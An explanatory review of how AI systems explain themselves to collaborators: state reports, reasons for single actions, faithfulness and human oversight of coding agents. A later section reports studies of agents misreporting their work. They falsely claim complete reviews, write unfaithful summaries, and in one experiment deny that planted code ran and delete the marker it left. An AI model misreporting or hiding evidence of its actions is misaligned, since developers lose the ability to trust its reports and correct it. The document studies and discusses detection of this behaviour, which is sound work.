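# How far an AI system can explain itself to the people it works with: states, actions and deeper understanding

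## Three levels at which an AI system can explain itself

An AI system can tell the people it works with what it is doing, give its reasons for a particular action, or help them understand how it makes decisions in general. Engineers have built systems that do some of this since the 1970s. Expert systems of that decade, which applied a specialist's if-then rules to a case, could print the rules they had used. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, started from what an operator needs to know to supervise an automatic system. The subject now also includes agents built on language models, which carry out long tasks with software tools and write fluent accounts of their own work.

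The person receiving the explanation is a collaborator, someone who shares a task with the system and must act on what it does or says. This includes a nurse waiting for a robot's delivery, but not an auditor who reads the robot's logs a year later.

### A delivery robot and two corridors

A hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to Ward 6. Corridor A is shorter, but corridor B is usually emptier. At 11 a.m. the robot takes corridor B, and a porter wants to know what is going on. *A Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2019) uses a similar choice for a robot going to a library; the hospital and its numbers are hypothetical.

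The robot could answer: "I am in corridor B on the third floor with one box for Ward 6. I have covered 70 of 180 metres. My battery is at 62 per cent, and I am 95 per cent sure of my position." This is a state-level explanation, in which the system reports what it perceives, what it is doing or has done, how far it has got and how sure it is, without giving reasons.

It could also answer, "I took corridor B because there were eight people in corridor A, and getting past them would have delayed me by more than the extra minute and a half that corridor B takes." That is an action-level explanation, an account of why the system took one action rather than another.

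Or it could describe its general rule: "I work out a cost for each route and take the cheaper one. Each minute counts 1 point, each person I have to pass counts half a point, and driving past a ward during its rest hour counts 3." As a formula:

cost = minutes + 0.5 × people passed + 3 × (1 if the route passes a resting ward, otherwise 0)

At eleven o'clock, corridor A takes 2 minutes with eight people to pass, which comes to 6 points. Corridor B takes 3.5 minutes with one person to pass, which comes to 4, so the robot takes B. At two in the afternoon both corridors are just as full, but patients in a ward on corridor B are resting. This raises B's total to 7, so the robot takes A. A porter who had heard only the action-level explanation would have expected B again, because corridor A is as crowded as it was in the morning. Understanding the rule would have let her predict A and shown her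 what to change if she disagreed. If she raised the weight per person from 0.5 to 0.7, corridor A would come to 7.6 points and corridor B to 7.2, and the robot would go back to B.

That porter has deep understanding, which means knowing how the system decides in general, well enough to predict and correct it in new situations. Deep understanding is something a person has, while the other two levels are kinds of message. One porter may learn nothing from hearing the robot recite its formula, and another may work out the pattern by watching the robot for a month.

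An explanation can get longer without moving up a level. In their library example, Sridharan and Meadows contrast a brief explanation, which considers only how crowded the corridors are, with an elaborate one that adds the robot's energy, its ability to move safely and its aim of finishing the task. Both explain the same choice. They treat this difference as one of three axes along which an explanation can vary. The second is how much of its plan the robot describes, from the last step alone to every step with its preconditions and effects. The third is how finely the robot represents the world, as whole rooms and cups or as floor cells and cup handles.

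### Basic terms

A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The robot's policy is its cost formula and the instruction to take the route with the lower score. The porter's mental model is her working idea of how the robot behaves and why. She has one even if nobody explains anything to her, and it may be wrong. Deep understanding is a mental model that matches the policy closely enough to give correct predictions.

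A match can also be lost over time. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that an agent built on a language model may change its policy between sessions. Its developer may update the model or change its standing instructions, the agent may gain access to new tools, and its memory of earlier sessions may alter what it retrieves and prioritizes. Some of these changes happen without the user's knowledge.

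An engineer wrote the delivery robot's policy, so anyone with access can read it. A neural network trained on thousands of past deliveries would also have a policy, but the rule "a resting ward counts 3" would be spread across a great many numerical weights rather than written on one line. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour.

If a language model steers the robot, there are two more records. The trace is the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to other software, such as the lift controller) and their results. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. It reads like an explanation of the answer, but only experiments can establish how far it reflects why the model answers as it does.

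An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the behaviour, not just plausible ones. Suppose the robot took corridor B only because its map marked corridor A as closed for cleaning. A separate program then writes the message to the porter from the camera image and mentions the eight people. They were there, and a crowd is a sensible reason for a detour, but the crowd did not affect the robot's choice. The porter finds this out when she clears the corridor and the robot still avoids it.

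Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when a nurse ticks off a delivery because the robot reported it, although the box is in Ward 5. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes two forms of the resulting error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert. In an error of commission, the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong.

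Transparency is how well a person can see and predict what the system is doing as it works. Explainability is the system's ability to give the reasons for its results, usually afterwards. Both definitions follow the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research on people who work with AI systems, mainly in military settings.

### How older schemes divide the subject

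The division into state, action and deep understanding is a working one, since researchers have not agreed on a scheme or even on the vocabulary. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, collected published definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability. They found that each of the four had been defined by at least one author as how understandable the system is to humans. They propose calling a system transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies what it has disclosed. By these definitions, the robot's position report is not an explanation. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, keeps these definitions and notes that researchers do not yet understand what agents should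 disclose and clarify at different levels of autonomy.

Verhagen and colleagues, following Walmsley, distinguish transparency about how a system behaves in general from transparency about how it reached a particular decision. This distinction supports separating a single decision from the general rule. Explainable AI researchers call the first kind of explanation global and the second local.

The oldest scheme described here is for expert systems. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) sorts their explanations into three categories and illustrates them with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of an engine failure. A reasoning trace explanation lists the steps that led to the conclusion: the user reported a spluttering engine, and the program has a rule linking that symptom to the filter. ("Trace" here means a list of rules applied, which is narrower than an agent's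 trace.) A strategic explanation describes the program's method: the engine has three subsystems, and the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fault there. A deep explanation draws on a causal model of the subject matter: a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

Southwick's "deep" explanation is therefore narrower than deep understanding. It gives the underlying reasons for a state or an action, which are facts about engines, not about the program. The delivery robot's equivalent would be "people in a corridor slow me down because I must stop whenever someone steps in front of me". That is true and useful, but a porter who knew it could not predict what the robot does at two in the afternoon. The strategic explanation comes closer to deep understanding because it describes how the program goes about its work.

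Southwick wanted the causal layer because rules alone had proved poor teaching material. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, contained a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. It could cite the rule in its explanations but not the reason for it, which is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. When the researcher William Clancey tried to build a tutoring system on MYCIN's rules, he found that they didn't include the reasons why a conclusion followed from its premises. The experts had known these reasons but left them out when they wrote the rules.

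Situation awareness is a concept from human factors that describes the person, not the machine. In 1995 Mica Endsley set out its three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. The porter perceives that the robot is in corridor B, comprehends that it is making a detour round a crowd, and projects that the medicines will arrive a little late. Verhagen and colleagues describe a framework by Sanneman and Shah that turns these levels directly into kinds of explanation, so that a system should explain what it did, why it did it and what it might do next.

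Chen and colleagues also started from Endsley, but their situation awareness-based agent transparency model lists what an interface should show the operator about an agent. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the predictions. In their model, the levels don't have to build on one another. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning.

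Chen's levels fit the working division only loosely, because level 1 already mixes states, goals and actions. It includes both "I am by the lift" and "I intend to take corridor B in order to reach Ward 6", although the second contains the beginning of a reason. Levels 2 and 3 also overlap, since Chen and colleagues list the agent's history of past performance under both. Another mismatch is that their model attaches uncertainty to predictions, whereas the delivery robot's 95 per cent concerns its present position. The National Academies cite a model by Endsley and Jones that allows for uncertainty at every stage: in the data, in the system's interpretation of them, in its projections and in whether the chosen action will work.

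Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorted the information by direction. Robot-to-human transparency covers what the robot should convey about itself and its surroundings, and Lyons divided it into four models. The intentional model covers what the robot is for and its general principles of behaviour, including whether it would ever override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers the principles by which it reaches decisions, and the environment model covers terrain, weather and time pressure. Lyons's example for the analytical model is a rescue robot that locates emergency zones from satellite images and ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over more of the steering on hearing that the ground sensors are compromised. This is an example of deep understanding because the operator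 didn't need an explanation of the robot's behaviour in that particular situation.

In the other direction, robot-of-human transparency, the robot conveys what it knows about the person. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. A delivery robot that told a nurse "I think you are busy, so I will wait at the desk" would be transparent in this direction. The working division has no separate category for such a message. It is partly a state report, since the nurse is among the things the robot perceives, and partly a reason for waiting.

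| Scheme | State-level explanation | Action-level explanation | Deep understanding | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwick | No category of its own | Reasoning trace and deep explanations | Strategic explanations, in part | "Deep" refers to causes in the subject matter, not to the system's policy |
| Endsley | Perception | Comprehension, in part | Comprehension and projection, in part | The levels describe a person's knowledge of a whole situation |
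| Chen and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 2 | No level of its own | Level 1 includes goals and proposed actions; level 3 is about predicted outcomes |
| Lyons | Task and environment models | Task model, in part | Intentional and analytical models | The robot's picture of the person has no separate place |

### During the task and after it

The National Academies distinguish display transparency from explainability by time. Display transparency gives a person a real-time understanding of the AI system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability is retrospective and provides the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. A screen at the nurses' station that shows the robot moving along corridor B is an example of display transparency, and an answer that evening to "why was the ten o'clock delivery late?" is an example of explainability.

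The committee drew the line there because of workload. A person in a busy moment cannot request or absorb a long explanation, so it has to come before a decision, when there is time to consider a recommendation, or afterwards in a review. The committee thinks that people in fast-moving situations will decide mainly from the display, and that explanations will help them indirectly by improving the mental model they use to read the display next time. When there is more time, both the display and the explanation can inform the decision directly.

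Real-time displays mostly report states, while reasons mostly come in backward-looking explanations, but there are exceptions. The committee notes that someone may offer reasons in anticipation of a question. A display can also convey a reason without words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed interface for controlling several unmanned vehicles, in which a larger icon means an earlier arrival at the target and the icon's opacity shows how well a vehicle's equipment suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle, and so gets an action-level explanation in time for the decision.

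Researchers disagree about which of the two matters more for systems that learn. Some argue that people's mental models will keep going out of date as a system changes, so people will depend more on the real-time display. Others, including Miller, whom the National Academies cite, argue that people in demanding military settings will have no attention to spare for checking the system's performance, so transparency will have to come from training and briefings beforehand or debriefings afterwards. The National Academies committee left the question open and asked for research on specific kinds of operation. Experiments that vary the amount of information on the display are relevant to part of this question.

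### Two questions about any explanation

A system may be unable to explain itself truthfully. A robot with a faulty wheel sensor will report the wrong position as if it were correct. A robot that runs on a trained network may be unable to determine which factor sent it down corridor B, yet still produce a fluent explanation about crowds.

An explanation can be judged by whether it helps the person who receives it. Southwick measured this by whether the user could act on the system's conclusion or refute it, and warned that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to challenge it. A truthful explanation can also fail this test. The National Academies borrow the word "soliloquies" for explanations that lay out a system's entire thought process, often in terms the listener doesn't understand or at unwanted length. For example, a nurse at a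 bedside could do nothing with an accurate printout of every route cost since the morning.

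## State reports and activity records

The delivery robot needs software to tell a porter what it is doing. This software reads some of the robot's internal variables, puts them into words, decides when to send a message and delivers it by screen or loudspeaker. Position and battery level are easy to report because a program can copy the numbers into a fixed sentence. The robot's current activity is harder to report because a learned policy may output only motor commands, such as "left wheel 0.4, right wheel 0.6", which don't tell a porter what the robot is doing.

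### Turning an agent's choices into messages

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using an agent that already works with named tasks. XAI is short for explainable AI. The study tested the agent in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which a person and a software agent share a kitchen, carry onions to a pot and serve the soup for points.

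The agent has two layers, both policies trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. The first, the Manager, picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", "place onion in pot" or "serve soup". The second, the Worker, turns that subtask into single moves on the game's grid. The Manager outputs no reason for its choice, but its output is always one of twelve labels, which a program can copy into a sentence. The resulting report is accurate because the same label controls the Worker.

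The Manager chooses afresh at every timestep, and the game ran at ten frames a second. Fernandes and Sardinha first tried showing the choices continuously, in a pilot with eight graduate students, who found the stream overwhelming. The Manager also kept changing its selection while the agent was steadily doing one job. That is normal for this type of policy but confusing to someone who reads each message as an intention. They therefore added a filter with four triggers:

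| Trigger | Condition | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target tile or one tile from its path | "Moving around you to [subtask]" |
| Critical path | The subtask is essential to progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup | "I'll [subtask]" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of tiles since its last message | "I'm going to [subtask]" |
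| Subtask change | The Manager has switched to a new subtask | "Now I'll [subtask]" |

The filter uses the subtask label, both players' positions and the distance the agent has walked. After each message, it blocks further messages for six seconds.

Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, each played four rounds of 80 seconds. Fourteen saw the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, ten heard the same sentences in a synthetic voice, and fourteen received no messages. The players without messages averaged 125 points and the others 114, but a gap this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.14). With so few players, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the messages may have slightly helped or hurt their scores.

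Scores rose by 9.3 points a round with messages and 4.6 without, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may help people adapt to the agent. But a straight line through the averages puts players with messages about 18 points behind those without in the first round and about 4 behind in the last, so they may just have been catching up.

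The clearest result was that players who received audio messages felt a weaker bond with the agent as a partner. On a seven-point scale, they rated that bond 3.23 on average, compared with 4.26 for players who received text and 4.65 for those who received no messages. The drop with audio remained statistically significant after a correction for testing thirteen scales at once.

### Why an accurate report is not a promise

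Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to broken expectations. A voice that keeps announcing intentions sounds like a teammate making commitments, and this agent could not keep any. Other factors may also have contributed. The synthetic voice varied in quality between browsers, and several players in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the game, so they had less chance to be disappointed. But one player who read the text noticed in the last two rounds that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another.

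The cause lies in the policy. The Manager's choice at time t is

z(t) = π(o(t))

where o(t) is what it observes at that moment and π is its policy. "I'm going to serve soup" is a correct report of z(t). A tenth of a second later the choice is π(o(t+1)), and neither the earlier choice nor the message about it appears in the formula. If the person has moved, the policy may select something else. It keeps no record of why the selection changed, so it could not explain the change either.

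The delivery robot would have the same problem if it recalculated its route penalties continually. At eleven o'clock corridor B has a penalty of 4 points and corridor A has 6, so the robot announces that it is taking B. Before it sets off, five more people walk into B, which raises the penalty there to 6.5, and the robot takes A instead. Its announcement was accurate when the porter heard it. To make the announcement binding, an engineer would have to add a rule such as "keep to the announced corridor unless it is blocked", and accept that the robot will sometimes take the slower route.

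Fernandes and Sardinha propose a similar change, a Manager that keeps a subtask for more than one timestep. They also want the agent to model its human teammate so that it can respond to the person's mistakes instead of only narrating its own work. Commitments remain an unsolved problem outside this game too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists poorly managed authority and commitments among the five main weaknesses of current human-agent systems.

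Agents built on language models can follow through on a stated decision, at least over a single step. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that two language models playing poker departed from an explicitly stated decision in only 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of cases. Extracting the decision from phrases in the models' free text instead gave an apparent rate of 22 to 26 per cent, so much of that inconsistency came from the measurement method. However, a poker move immediately follows the decision, while a plan for an hour's work leaves far more time for new observations to change the agent's course.

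### Reporting what the agent believes about its partner

The Overcooked agent reported only its own activity. An agent can also report what it believes about the person, which Lyons called robot-of-human transparency. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested whether this helps. In their game, the participant moves a worker to one of several numbered stations. A software fetcher has to infer which one from the worker's movements and bring the right tool. The pair scores better if it needs fewer steps.

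The fetcher keeps a probability for each station. Whenever the worker steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescales them all to sum to 1. Once a station's probability passes 0.95, the fetcher treats that station as the goal. Suppose four stations start out equal and the worker takes a step that leads away from three of them. The fourth station's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.87. A second such step raises it to 0.99, and the fetcher sets off.

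One group of participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible. Another could press a button to see this information, and a third never saw it. Among the 279 participants analyzed, the three groups did not differ significantly in number of steps (p = 0.97), time, mental workload or satisfaction.

Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude from written answers that sharing the beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. In the group without the information, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the fetcher's behaviour, while 49 per cent of those who always saw it described deliberate attempts to influence the fetcher. ChatGPT sorted the answers into themes, and one of the researchers checked its work. These answers are much weaker evidence than the null result on performance, especially since the satisfaction questionnaire showed no reliable difference.

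The researchers suggest that interpreting the display may have caused brief moments of overload that the workload questionnaire missed. Another possibility is that the display showed people little they couldn't already see. Across all groups, 65 per cent noted that the fetcher responded to which way the worker moved.

### What a trace contains and what a summary leaves out

An agent built on a language model can do almost anything its tools allow, rather than working from a fixed list of subtasks, and it describes its work in free text. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what the user of such an agent needs to know: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it achieved the goal and whether it changed anything else. The last item matters because an agent that repairs a bug may also remove an unrelated feature.

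The trace should contain most of these facts. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) define each trace entry by the action, the state in which the agent took it, the output, the time and the resulting state. They distinguish twelve kinds of action for OpenCode, the coding agent they worked with, including calling the language model to plan, reading and searching files, writing code, asking the user for permission, running commands and handing part of the job to a subagent (a second agent working for the first). Another is compaction, in which the agent compresses the earlier history because it no longer fits into the model's working context.

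Few people can read an agent's full activity record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents, which contained 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 per session. Each call may return a whole file or pages of test output, so developers mostly rely on the summary the agent writes at the end.

Those summaries referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log. Summaries are meant to leave things out, but the proportion of actions covered was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer cannot tell from a summary's coverage whether something went wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the summaries with the plans the agents had stated beforehand. In general the summaries did not resemble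 the plan more than the work actually done, but the further the work departed from the plan, the more they tended to resemble the plan instead.

### How developers check on coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Before the agent started work, the developers wrote standing instructions, listed actions it must never take and drafted a plan with it. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and when they looked at its action log or reasoning text, they mostly skimmed.

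Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers split their projects into small tasks that the agents finished quickly. People might have more reason to watch when tasks run for hours. A few developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code because colleagues on a larger system relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked.

The developers used four shortcuts in the review itself. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything that looked odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Developers under time pressure can hardly avoid such shortcuts, but the first is risky given Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's findings. If summaries lean towards the plan when the work has departed from it, a developer who checks the summary against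 the plan may find that they agree in the very cases where both misdescribe the work.

Researchers have tried two ways of making the trace itself easier to use. One is to have software write a structured explanation of it. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, collected 32 failed runs of a coding agent and built a system on GPT-4 that sorts each failure into a category, draws a flow chart of the run, and describes the cause and possible remedies. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants then tried to find the causes of failures with different aids:

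| Aid | Technical participants: correct cause | Non-technical participants: correct cause | Technical participants: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 42% | 18% | 8.4 minutes |
| Raw trace and a general chatbot's explanation | 68% | 52% | 5.2 minutes |
| Structured explanation | 89% | 76% | 3.0 minutes |

These figures should be treated with caution because each participant saw only one failure with each aid, and Joshi was testing his own system. The paper is also inconsistent, since its table of failures lists one planning failure out of 32 while its discussion puts planning failures at 43.8 per cent. GPT-4 chose the right category for only 26 of the 32 failures, so a developer who reads the explanation instead of the trace will sometimes get a clear explanation of the wrong problem.

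The other way is to rearrange the trace without replacing it. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries and preferred to see actions they could verify. The researchers then built VibeTrace, which draws the trace as a branching diagram. Each node is an action, sized by how long it took, and failed actions are red. Clicking a node opens the underlying record.

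They tested the diagram with 20 participants, who answered ten multiple-choice questions about real traces, five with the diagram and five with OpenCode's ordinary text log. Participants answered 95 per cent correctly in an average of 44.0 seconds with the diagram, compared with 76 per cent in 99.7 seconds with the log. The tool's developers designed this test too, but the comparison is cleaner than Joshi's because both formats showed the same traces and neither included a ready-made diagnosis.

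Eight experienced users also tried VibeTrace on longer tasks. One of them had asked an agent to compare two interface designs and turn the comparison into a web page, which never appeared. The diagram showed three red nodes. The first was a web search that had hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because nobody had given the agent permission to use the tool for writing files. It had tried to put all its notes into a single command, which the computer rejected as too long, and had then called the file-writing tool anyway.

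VibeTrace also lets the user go back to an earlier action and start a new branch from there. In another case, the agent had built a meal-planning application in the wrong visual style. The user went back to just before building began, keeping the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. The system can turn such corrections into instructions for later tasks. On 20 programming problems, the agent's success rate rose from 65 to 68 per cent with these instructions, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. The corrections in that test came from an automatic checker, so the result provides little evidence of how well people can steer an agent.

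### Claims of work the agent did not do

Summaries also contain false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context. The researchers used recorded tool calls to establish which files each agent had opened, leniently counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of covered files.

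In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file out of its review. It honestly disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of these incomplete reviews. In 52.8 per cent of them it explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it kept silent about the gap. The models differed in how they misled the reader. Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews but never just kept silent about a gap. Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage in about 10 per cent and kept silent in 66 per cent.

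The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened them all.

Developers meet the same problem in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work before them, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37 per cent). The term covers claims about what the agent did and found, not about the causes of its behaviour. It also includes claims that go further than the evidence, so some of the 162 reports may have been right by luck.

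Yang and colleagues studied a second set of 339 claims, which agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated success. Others misreported an observation, cited evidence that didn't support the point or gave a faulty technical explanation. Sorting out a challenged report took another 4.3 messages from the user on average, and nearly 13 minutes of recorded working time from the agent.

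Model developers also measure this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic publishes scores for false claims of completion in the system cards for its Claude 5 models (the safety reports that accompany a release), and acknowledges there that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

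The rate depends heavily on the task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents' claims of completion with the results of hidden tests, in an experiment of more than 500 work steps, and confirmed only 13 overclaims. In all 288 steps with readable tool calls, the agent had run the test suite before writing its final message. The gap between the two studies may be partly because running a test suite takes one command, while reviewing a large collection takes many separate reads.

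None of these figures shows that the agents intended to deceive anyone. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, defines them as a mismatch between the report and the recorded work, whatever the intent, and Smyth and colleagues also make no assumption about intent. Training may contribute to false reports. Yang and colleagues point out that current training signals may favour correct code and answers that sound complete, while the accuracy of the agent's account is harder to measure. If an evaluator rewards claims of success without checking them, training on its scores can reinforce such claims.

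### Why a record from outside the agent is better evidence

A language model cannot open a file by itself. It writes a request, and the software around it, often called a harness, opens the file, returns the contents and logs the action. If the model never makes the request, the harness has nothing to log. However, the model can write "I reviewed all 40 files" after opening only 12, because it generates that sentence in the same way as any other text.

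Some parts of a trace are therefore better evidence than others. The tool calls and their results come from the harness, while the messages between them are the agent's own account. A developer who wants to know whether the tests passed should check the test program's output rather than rely on the agent's report.

The harness must keep its log where the agent cannot change it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes agents working in folders where a planted file could run in place of a genuine software component. In some final reports, the agent mentioned the security problem but denied that the planted code had run, although independent logs showed that it had. In other runs, the agent deleted or overwrote the file that the code had left as a marker, so someone who inspected only the folder afterwards would have missed what happened.

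A log can also be incomplete. Some coding tools store a subagent's actions in a separate file, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect these records before they could tell which files an agent had covered. Without that step, they would have wrongly concluded that some agents had skipped files that a subagent had read.

Even a complete log shows only what the agent did, not whether it worked. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent edited the code and said the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The log would have confirmed the edit, but only a check of the database itself could have shown that the claim was false. The new code discarded every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

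Comparing a report with the log takes time that developers don't have, so Yang and colleagues automated it. Their detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into separate claims and searches the log for support for each one. On 419 reports it scored 93 per cent on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector returns its evidence with each verdict, so a developer can check a disputed claim without reading the whole log.

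## Reasons for a single action

The delivery robot's log can show that it entered corridor B at 11.02. To explain that action, the robot has to say why it went there instead of somewhere else. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and an answer that ignores the alternative doesn't help them.

### Why this rather than that?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain events to one another. One of its main findings is that people want contrastive explanations, which answer the question "Why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the person expected instead.

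People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unstated. A porter who asks "Why did you take corridor B?" may mean "rather than corridor A" or "rather than wait until corridor A cleared". "Because there were eight people in corridor A" answers the first question but not the second, because a crowd is as much a reason to wait as to make a detour. Miller notes that people are good at inferring the foil from words and tone, while a machine may have to ask for it or guess it from what would normally have happened.

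Once the foil is clear, the answer can be short. A complete account of why the robot is in corridor B would include its order from the pharmacy, its charged battery and its working wheels. These would have taken it down corridor A just as well, so none of them explains why it chose B. Miller takes this argument from the philosopher Peter Lipton. *Explainable AI* (2017) concludes from it that a system can answer a contrastive question completely without identifying every cause of its action.

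The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, doubt that every why-question contains a hidden foil. They argue that people who ask out of curiosity may want a full causal explanation, and ask contrastive questions mainly when something surprises them. A question can also contrast actions at different times. "Why did you take B at eleven but A at two?" is harder for the robot to answer than a question about either trip alone, because the answer has to mention the resting ward as well as the crowd.

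*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between two outcomes: "Corridor B had seven fewer people, which outweighed the extra minute and a half." A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to another outcome: "If there had been three people in corridor A instead of eight, I would have gone that way." The two kinds are harder to tell apart when there are only two options.

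Most of Miller's evidence is about how people explain things to each other. He thinks it applies to machines too, because people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kinds of explanation from them. That is plausible, but designers still have to test whether a particular explanation helps.

### Splitting a value into its parts

Suppose the hospital replaces the robot's written cost formula with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. For each available action, the robot now estimates a value, the total future reward it expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. It gives corridor A a value of −11 and corridor B a value of −9. These numbers are larger than the earlier route costs because they cover the rest of the delivery. The robot takes B because −9 is higher, but a porter would learn nothing from hearing that.

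Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, make the comparison informative by splitting it up. The designer first divides the reward into types that mean something to people, such as time and crowding. The robot then learns a separate value for each type, and the values add up to the total:

value of an action = its time part + its crowding part

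| Part of the value | Corridor A | Corridor B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −6 | −8 | −2 |
| Crowding | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Total | −11 | −9 | +2 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. Corridor B is worse by 2 on time and better by 4 on crowding, so it is better by 2 overall. The robot can say, "I took corridor B because avoiding the crowd was worth more than the time I lost."

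A reward with ten or more types would produce a long list, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. The program adds up all the disadvantages of the chosen action. It then selects advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. Finally, it includes the fewest disadvantages needed to show why every selected advantage was necessary.

At two in the afternoon, for example, the crowding is the same but a ward on corridor B is resting, which lowers B's score by 3 points to −12, so the robot takes A. Corridor A is 4 points worse than B for crowding. Its 3-point advantage for not disturbing the ward is too small to outweigh this, so the program adds its 2-point advantage for time, which makes 5. The explanation therefore mentions all three factors: "I took corridor A because it is faster and has no resting ward, and together these outweigh the crowd."

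The separate parts are informative only if they describe what the robot will do next. An earlier algorithm called HRA trained each part as if that part alone would choose all future actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world containing gold bars, a treasure, cliffs and a monster. The agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, then kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, while the gold part predicted that the agent could stay, collect the gold and still have the treasure afterwards. But the treasure part didn't favour going for the gold, so the agent never did.

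Their own method first adds all the parts together to find the best next action, and then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take it:

new part = (1 − α) × old part + α × (reward of this type now + γ × this part's value for the best next action)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ, slightly less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts converge to their correct values if the program stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although in the grid world the network's values came very close to the correct ones.

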